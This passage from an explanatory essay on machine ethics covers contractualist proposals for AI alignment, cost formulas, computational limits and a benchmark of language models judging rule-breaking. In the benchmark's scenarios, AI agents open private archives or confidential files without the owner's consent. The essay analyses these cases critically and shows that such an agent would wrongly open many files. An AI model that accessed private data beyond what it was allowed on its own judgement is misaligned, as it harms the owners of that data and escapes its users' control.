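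Awad and colleagues hope that this process will also teach us about human morality. Doctors who ration ventilators may follow principles they have never stated, and which differ from one doctor to the next. Somebody writing a program to help them would have to state those principles precisely, which might reveal contradictions or biases.

When a principle and a judgement conflict, the method doesn't determine which should give way. In 2016, Germany set up a commission on the ethics of self-driving cars, which ruled that a car must not use people's ages to decide whom to save. In surveys, however, the public was typically willing to save the young over the old. Awad and colleagues describe several ways to respond to such conflicts. Policymakers could use public opinion only to choose between principles that experts find equally defensible, or they could give the public more information. They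 could also try to work out what people would think if they were better informed and less biased. To study how kidneys should be allocated, researchers have asked people which facts about a patient should matter, and had them choose between pairs of patients to find out how much each fact counts.

Evidence about function could help us decide which moral judgements to revise. Kitcher thinks reflective equilibrium is a rough version of a better method, which would identify the functions of ethics and look for principles that fulfil them. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, by Caviola and Greene, makes the more modest claim that psychology cannot show a moral theory to be correct, but can cast doubt on intuitions that people use as evidence. In one study it describes, 59% of participants approved of using a switch to drop a man through a trapdoor to stop a runaway trolley, but only 31% approved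 of pushing him by hand. Greene thinks the aversion to pushing is a learned habit, which is useful because violence usually does harm.

Few people would say that touching the man makes such a large moral difference, so designers could reasonably give this part of the judgement less weight. But to do so, they have to assume that preventing harm is what matters. Someone who thinks a person has a right not to be attacked could explain the same results by saying that pushing makes the violation easier to notice. To reach reflective equilibrium, the designers would also have to test the supposed purpose against other judgements, and might revise it.

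### Goal, limit or knowledge

Designers of an AI assistant could use an account of morality's function as the assistant's goal, as a limit on which goals are acceptable, or as knowledge that helps the assistant interpret human rules. The objections do not apply equally to all three uses.

These problems are most damaging if designers make the function of human morality an artificial assistant's goal. The designers may have misidentified the function, or chosen one that morality no longer has. Even if they have the right one, the assistant will pursue its bad effects along with the good ones, and may ignore people whose cooperation nobody needs. The comparison with the traffic light helps only if the designers can show independently that the function is worth serving.

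The function of human morality could serve as a limit on an assistant's goals, ruling out any that stop people from doing what they rely on morality to do. Suppose the assistant's goal is the welfare of the staff, and it opens any food drawer for somebody hungrier than its owner. This might do some good for a week, until everybody stopped bringing food. The designers could forbid the assistant to undermine trust in this way without deciding which theory of morality is correct, since most of the theories would count the loss of trust as a failure. They also wouldn't need to consider whether the assistant has a reputation or an outside option, because the limit concerns its effects on people.

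Smith's and Buchanan's objections still apply. A strict ban on disrupting cooperation would stop the assistant from helping someone like Woolman and do nothing for the cleaner who is afraid to complain. The designers would have to protect people's basic interests separately, and let those protections override the ban when the two conflict.

The case for using the function of human morality as knowledge is much stronger than the case for adopting it as a goal. To understand what the colleague means by "help yourselves", the assistant has to know why she says it. It can understand people's purposes without approving of all of them. For example, it can work out that a ban on discussing pay helps keep wages low, and it need not help enforce the ban. If some accusations are attempts to win allies, an assistant that knows this can check the facts before repeating one.

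Smyth's objection is the most serious one here, because an assistant that relies on a rule's outdated function could misread the rule. Suppose the office banned eating at desks years ago because of mice. It has since moved to a building without mice, and the staff keep the rule because one of them has a severe peanut allergy. An assistant that knew only the rule's original purpose might let the worker eat a peanut granola bar at his desk if he left no crumbs.

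## Building and testing machines to a moral specification

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, argue that agreement should be a goal for AI systems as well as an account of how people judge. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act on suitable values. Designers have to choose the values and find a technique that gets a system to follow them. Levine and colleagues think that, when choosing values, designers should already consider the time and information that decisions require. An AI system will seldom have enough of either to work out what everyone affected would agree to, so it needs less demanding methods and a way of choosing between them. A later version of the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

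Some researchers prefer agreement as a goal because people who disagree about values can still settle on principles they all accept, without one side imposing its view. An agreement counts only if everyone who joins can expect to do better than they would under their best alternative, and if nobody deceives, manipulates or coerces anyone. Researchers who prefer another goal, such as total welfare, could use the same approach.

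The methods come from the theory of human moral cognition, and some already have counterparts in AI. Developers train models on examples of good answers. Levine and colleagues compare this to following precedent, because the model tends to treat each new case like the examples it most resembles. A separate program could enforce rules by checking each action before the system takes it. For more important decisions, the system could simulate a negotiation between the people affected, or designers could consult real people through a citizens' assembly.

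Information about a rule's purpose would also help a system interpret it. A sign that says "emergency vehicles only" probably shouldn't stop a doctor who arrives in her own car, but may well exclude an ambulance driver who is visiting a friend. Levine and colleagues also imagine a town that bans noise after 10 pm. If all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, an AI system with that information could justify an exception. This seems a good use of the theory because the neighbours have actually consented, whereas a system that only predicts their consent has weaker grounds for breaking the rule.

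### Subtracting a cost from a product

Levine and colleagues suggest measuring how good an arrangement is by its Nash product. A system should then choose the method for which

expected product of the gains − cost of the method

is greatest. The cost can include computing, storing complicated rules and asking people what they want. As in the human theory, extra effort is worthwhile only if it improves the result by enough.

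However, the formula can give different answers when only the units change. The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from the paper.

| Method | Product of gains | Cost | Score | Score after doubling one person's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a rule | 20 | 1 | **19** | 40 − 1 = 39 |
| Simulate a negotiation | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 − 40 = **60** |

At first the rule wins by 19 to 10. If we then measure one person's gains in units half the size, every number for that person doubles, and negotiation wins by 60 to 39, even though nobody's situation or wishes have changed. Nash's own solution does not depend on the choice of units, but subtracting a fixed cost makes the result depend on it.

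Adding people can have the same effect. If a third person would gain 2 units whichever method the system used, both products would double and negotiation would again score higher. But if she gained only half a unit, both products would halve and the rule would score higher, 9 to −15. How hard a system thinks about two people's dispute could therefore depend on whether it counts a bystander who has no stake in the choice of method.

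Losses cause a further problem, because if one person loses 4 and another loses 5, the product is 20, the same as if they had gained those amounts. Nash avoided this by considering only agreements from which everybody gains. But a quick method can easily select an arrangement that leaves people worse off, so the formula needs a separate way of handling losses.

The problem with units is easier to fix. Negotiation produces 2.5 times the rule's product in both columns, so designers could compare ratios instead of differences. Suppose they decide that doubling the product is worth 50 units of computing. A 2.5-fold increase is about 1.3 doublings, so it is worth about 66 units. Negotiation uses only 39 more units than the rule, so the system should negotiate. If a doubling were worth only 20 units, the increase would be worth about 26, and the system should follow the rule. The units used to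 measure the product no longer matter, but somebody has to decide how much computing a better agreement is worth. If the company that runs the system pays for the computing, it has a reason to set that value low.

### A fairer kind of contract

In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest modifying resource-rational contractualism to centre on impartial deliberation. They think the modified theory could be used to identify principles for alignment and to guide efficient moral reasoning in AI systems. Both also worked on the original alignment proposal.

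The modification would matter most when people have unequal alternatives. Suppose an AI assistant has to divide ten hours of a technician's time between two teams. If they can't agree, the first team can get six hours of equally good help elsewhere, and the second can get none. The Nash product is greatest when the first team gets eight hours and the second gets two. The ban on coercion doesn't change this, because the first team hasn't threatened anybody. If the teams deliberated impartially, they would probably ignore the first team's alternative or even give the second team more time because of it.

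Impartial deliberation seems closer to what most people would want from an office assistant, but it is harder to specify. A bargaining formula requires numbers for each team's gains and alternatives. An account of impartial deliberation has to specify which reasons count, such as urgency, need or past contributions, and how much weight each gets. Until it does, two designers could build assistants that divide the hours differently and both claim to have followed it. Designers who say their system follows the human theory should also say which version they used, since *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* revises it.

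### Problems that faster computers can't solve

Stenseke asks whether powerful machines would still need moral shortcuts, by examining how the computation a moral problem requires grows as the problem gets bigger. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as its square or cube. For an intractable problem, the number of steps may double each time the problem gets slightly bigger, so faster hardware makes little difference.

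For example, a contract with 50 optional clauses has about a million billion possible versions. A machine that evaluated a billion versions per second would need 13 days to consider them all. With 60 clauses, it would need about 37 years. Stenseke makes the same calculation for choosing the best salad from 60 ingredients but gives 37 billion years, which seems to be a mistake.

Stenseke applies this kind of analysis to problems from three traditions in ethics. Consequentialists want the plan with the best results, but the number of possible plans grows very quickly, and an agent may have to infer causes from uncertain evidence or act in surroundings it can only partly observe. Rule-followers have to apply general rules to particular situations, draw logical conclusions from them, and allow for other people's strategies. Virtue ethicists emphasise learning good character from experience, which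 also runs into computational limits. Stenseke finds such difficulties in all three traditions and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Some of the problems are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can solve every case, however long it runs.

This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but it is less relevant to ordinary cases because results of this kind usually describe the worst case. If each clause in the contract can be judged separately, a machine needs only 60 decisions instead of a billion billion evaluations. The difficulty arises when clauses interact, as when a worker would accept night shifts only together with higher pay. The results also apply to several moral theories, so they don't show which goal a machine's shortcuts should approximate.

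Computer scientists widely believe that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. This suggests that an AI system could search for an arrangement that might suit everyone, and the people affected could check whether it leaves them better off. They might not be able to tell whether a better arrangement exists, but they wouldn't have to rely on the system's prediction of what they would accept.

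### Counting more people or looking further ahead

A system with limited computing power also has to decide what to leave out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, analyse this choice in terms of breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of people or groups that the system represents separately, plus the number of links between them. Depth is the number of steps ahead for which it works out the consequences. If *b* is breadth and *H* is depth, they model the cost as

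cost = α × b + β × b × H^p

The first part is the cost of representing the situation, and the second is the cost of working out what will happen. The constants α and β are positive, and *p* is at least 1.

Suppose all three constants are 1 and the system has a budget of 100. If four people all affect one another, there are six links between them, so the breadth is 10. The system can look nine steps ahead, which uses the whole budget (10 + 10 × 9 = 100). If nine people all affect one another, there are 36 links and the breadth is 45. The system can then look only one step ahead, because a second step would bring the total to 135.

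Kanwal and colleagues show why this matters with a small model of a social network made up of two extremists, two moderates, and a connector who links the two pairs. A moderator can sanction some of these users. A sanction makes a user less polarised at first but also resentful, and the resentment gradually raises polarisation again and spreads through the network. The table gives the total welfare under each policy over different numbers of steps. All the totals are negative, so the best policy is the one with the total closest to zero.

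| Steps ahead | No sanctions | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | **−0.088** |
| 10 | −1.304 | **−0.581** | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | **−0.634** | −0.955 |

A system that looks only two steps ahead will sanction the connector too, because this quickly cuts off the extremists' influence. It doesn't account for the resentment that later spreads through the connector's many links. This mistake makes the long-run outcome worse by about 0.32. A system can make the same mistake for lack of breadth. If it treats the extremists and the connector as one group, it has to sanction all three or none of them, however far ahead it looks. But it can safely treat the five users as three groups (extremists, connector and moderates), since this still allows it to sanction only the extremists.

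The example shows how two systems with the same values could make different decisions. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Kanwal and colleagues chose the numbers themselves. They set resentment to fade by only 5% at each step. If it faded much faster, sanctioning the connector might be the best policy in the long run as well.

They use the same approach to interpret ethical theories as strategies for different conditions. Utilitarians count many people and add up their welfare in a simple way, while contractualists consider fewer people but examine their objections more closely. Deontology rules out some actions so that an agent has fewer to compare. In virtue ethics, the agent relies on dispositions it has already learned, which is useful when there is no time to think.

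Kanwal and colleagues measure every strategy's mistakes against a sum of welfare over people, relationships and time. This standard is not neutral, although they say they aren't arguing for any particular ethical theory. Their utilitarian tries to maximise this sum as far ahead as it can see, whereas their contractualist tries to make the person who does worst do as well as possible. If protecting that person lowers the total, the contractualist has made a mistake by this standard, even with unlimited computing power. Levine and colleagues assume the opposite, treating sums of welfare as approximations to agreement.

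Contractualism also means different things in the two papers. Suppose one arrangement gives two people gains of 5 and 10, and another gives them 6 and 7. The first has the larger Nash product (50 against 42), but the second is better for whoever gains least (6 against 5). A designer of a "contractualist" system would have to choose one of these standards before deciding how to approximate it.

Kanwal and colleagues recommend AI systems whose moral reasoning expands as they get more resources, instead of systems that copy human judgements and their limitations. This makes sense for mistakes that come from considering too few people or steps. But more computing power brings a system closer to the goal its designers chose, so it won't correct a bad goal.

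### Hank's neighbour and Chloe's email

Levine and colleagues tested their proposal on four language models: DeepSeek R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The models read short stories and answered a yes-or-no moral question about each. The researchers used 130 of the stories, which were new versions of the one about Hank and his neighbour's property, to develop their prompts, the written instructions that accompany a story. In one version, Hank would get $1 million for replacing a flower with a plastic one. In another, he would get 10 cents for pouring concrete down the drains.

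A further 240 stories concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf. In 120 "hard" cases, breaking a rule would do little harm and benefit everyone involved. For example, an agent needs an old work email to save a project that would bring the team a $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of job security, but the email is in the private archive of a team member who can't be reached. In the other 120, the "easy" cases, breaking the rule would do serious harm for a small benefit. In one, an agent could save its user about 15 minutes by opening a file of confidential genetic data.

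Each model judged the stories with four prompts. The first asked only for an answer. The second told the model to find an obvious rule and apply it, and the third told it to simulate a negotiation between everyone affected. The fourth told it to choose between these two methods, and to simulate the negotiation only if the situation was unusual and at least moderately important. The table summarises the results for the stories about AI agents.

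| Prompt | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Length of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | Nearly perfect | Reasonable, but clearly lower | One word |
| Follow a rule | Nearly perfect | Low | Short |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Longest |
| Choose a method | Nearly perfect | Between the rule and the negotiation | Medium, and longer for hard cases |

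The last prompt therefore did roughly what the theory recommends, and it helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most. But it didn't tell the models to calculate any products or subtract any costs, so the experiment avoids the problem with units but provides no evidence for the formula.

Levine and colleagues measured effort in tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces, because longer responses cost more and take more time. But models like these can reason at length before they give a visible answer, so even a one-word reply may have taken a lot of computing. An appendix reports these reasoning tokens separately. Levine and colleagues also say that more work is needed to establish whether the extra effort made the models more accurate.

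### Who decided which answers were right?

Levine and colleagues decided on the correct answers themselves by working out what would benefit everyone in each story. Their negotiation prompt tells the model to look for the outcome that benefits everyone and to treat it as the moral answer, regardless of any other ideas about rights or virtue. A high score therefore shows that a model can apply this standard when told to, but not that the standard is right. The rule prompt was bound to do badly on the hard cases because it allows hardly any exceptions, and the correct answer in every hard case is to break the rule.

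The standard also differs from what many people think. In the earlier study of human judgements about Hank, most participants rejected every request they saw, so a model that judged as they did would have got the hard cases wrong. Levine and colleagues could reasonably reply that they are aiming for an ideal agreement, not a summary of public opinion. But then the scores measure how closely a model follows their theory, and someone who thinks that Hank should respect his neighbour's property would mark the same answers differently.

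We also can't tell from the scores whether the models were judging by agreement or by welfare. In the hard cases, breaking the rule brings a large total benefit and does little harm, and in the easy cases it does more harm than good, so a system that added up welfare would give the same answers as one that looked for an agreement. Separating the two would require stories like the middle drawer case, in which the owner would refuse despite a large overall gain.

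Levine and colleagues wrote the agent stories with the help of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models they tested. They had it turn hard cases into easy ones and vice versa, then write three versions of each story with small changes, so the 240 stories cover far fewer than 240 different situations.

The equal numbers of hard and easy cases could give a misleading impression of how safe an agent would be. Suppose an agent gets 90% of the hard cases right and 95% of the easy ones, for an overall score of 92.5%. At work, it comes across 1,000 private files, and only 50 of the owners would agree to let it open them. It will open 45 of those 50 files. It will also open about 48 (5%) of the other 950, wrongly judging that their owners would agree. So more than half of the files it opens will belong to people who would have refused. Levine and colleagues recognise that future tests should use cases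 that represent the situations agents face.

The four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released more capable ones. The extra guidance helped the smallest model most, so newer models may need it less, but finding out would require rerunning the test. That should be fairly easy because the code and stories are public, though no independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

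### What if every agent did that?

The experiment covered only rules and negotiation, but the proposal also includes universalization. Levine and colleagues call universalization a promising way for AI systems to cooperate in some shared-resource problems. They cite 2024 simulations by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, who studied whether a society of language-model agents would learn to use a resource sustainably.

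A simple example shows how universalization could help. Suppose four agents fish in a lake that holds 80 fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to a maximum of 80. If each agent takes 10 fish, 40 remain and the lake fills up again. If one agent takes 15 while the others take 10, 35 remain and grow to 70, which looks like a small loss to an agent considering only its own choice. But if all four take 15, only 20 remain and grow to 40, too few for each agent to take 15 again the next month. An agent that works out what would happen if everyone took 15 can foresee this shortage.

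This question may be more useful for AI agents than for people. A person who drops litter knows that most others won't copy her. But if four agents run on the same model and receive the same information, they are quite likely to make the same choice, so for them, imagining that everyone does the same is partly a prediction. This also makes experiments harder to interpret, since an agent that holds back might be expecting the others to do the same rather than judging the act by a general rule. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling an agent that the other three follow a fixed program and will take 10 fish whatever the agent does.

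Universalization still depends on how an agent describes its act. "Take 15 fish" would empty the lake if everyone did it, but "take 15 fish if nobody else takes more than 10" would not. If every agent uses the second description and wrongly assumes that nobody else is taking more than 10, they will still empty the lake.

### Competence or imitation

Haas, Levine and Gabriel, who all worked on the alignment proposal, also helped write a roadmap for evaluating moral competence in language models, which *Nature* published in February 2026. Competence is hard to establish because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. A model may give a good answer because it has identified what matters in a case, or because the case resembles others it has read. A model that relies on resemblance would score just as well on a familiar test, but it is more likely to go wrong when an unfamiliar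 case looks like a familiar one.

The simplest way to distinguish them is to vary the important facts separately. In the story about Chloe's email, the agent's reason for opening the archive could be strong or weak, and Chloe could be someone who would agree or refuse. Suppose that when she would refuse, her objection outweighs saving ten minutes but not saving the project. The table shows how three kinds of system would then judge opening the archive. The third has learned only that exceptions usually involve large sums of money.

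| Benefit of opening the archive | Would Chloe agree? | Follows agreement | Follows total welfare | Looks for large sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the $1.2 million project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saves the $1.2 million project | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saves ten minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Saves ten minutes | No | No | No | No |

The hard and easy cases in Levine and colleagues' experiment resemble the top and bottom rows, where all three systems agree. Testing a system on the middle rows would show which facts its answers depend on. Researchers should also change details that shouldn't matter, such as Chloe's name or the order of the sentences, and check that the answer stays the same.

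Tests should also use situations that can't have appeared in the models' training data. Stories about Hank were in print by 2024, so models released in 2025 may have been trained on them. A better test might describe an invented community with an unfamiliar rule and explain the rule's purpose. The model would then judge cases in which following the rule no longer serves that purpose. If it makes sensible exceptions, it is unlikely to be repeating an answer from its training data.

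A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than it seems. When DeepSeek R1 simulated the negotiation about the email, it wrote that Chloe would probably consent because she would benefit from the project's success. It could have drawn this from the story, which described her as wanting the project to succeed and perhaps feeling only momentary surprise. The model may also have reached its answer first and then written a negotiation to support it. To test this, researchers could edit the reasoning so that Chloe refuses, then let the model finish. If the answer is still yes, it doesn't depend on the negotiation.

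An agent's answers to stories also may not predict what it will do. Researchers could put the agent in a copy of an office computer system, give it the deadline and the access, and see whether it opens the archive. They should give it more options than answering yes or no. In its simulated negotiation, DeepSeek R1 considered searching other team members' archives and asking senior management, but rejected both because they might take too long or not work. A realistic test would let the agent try these options before opening the archive and record whether it does.
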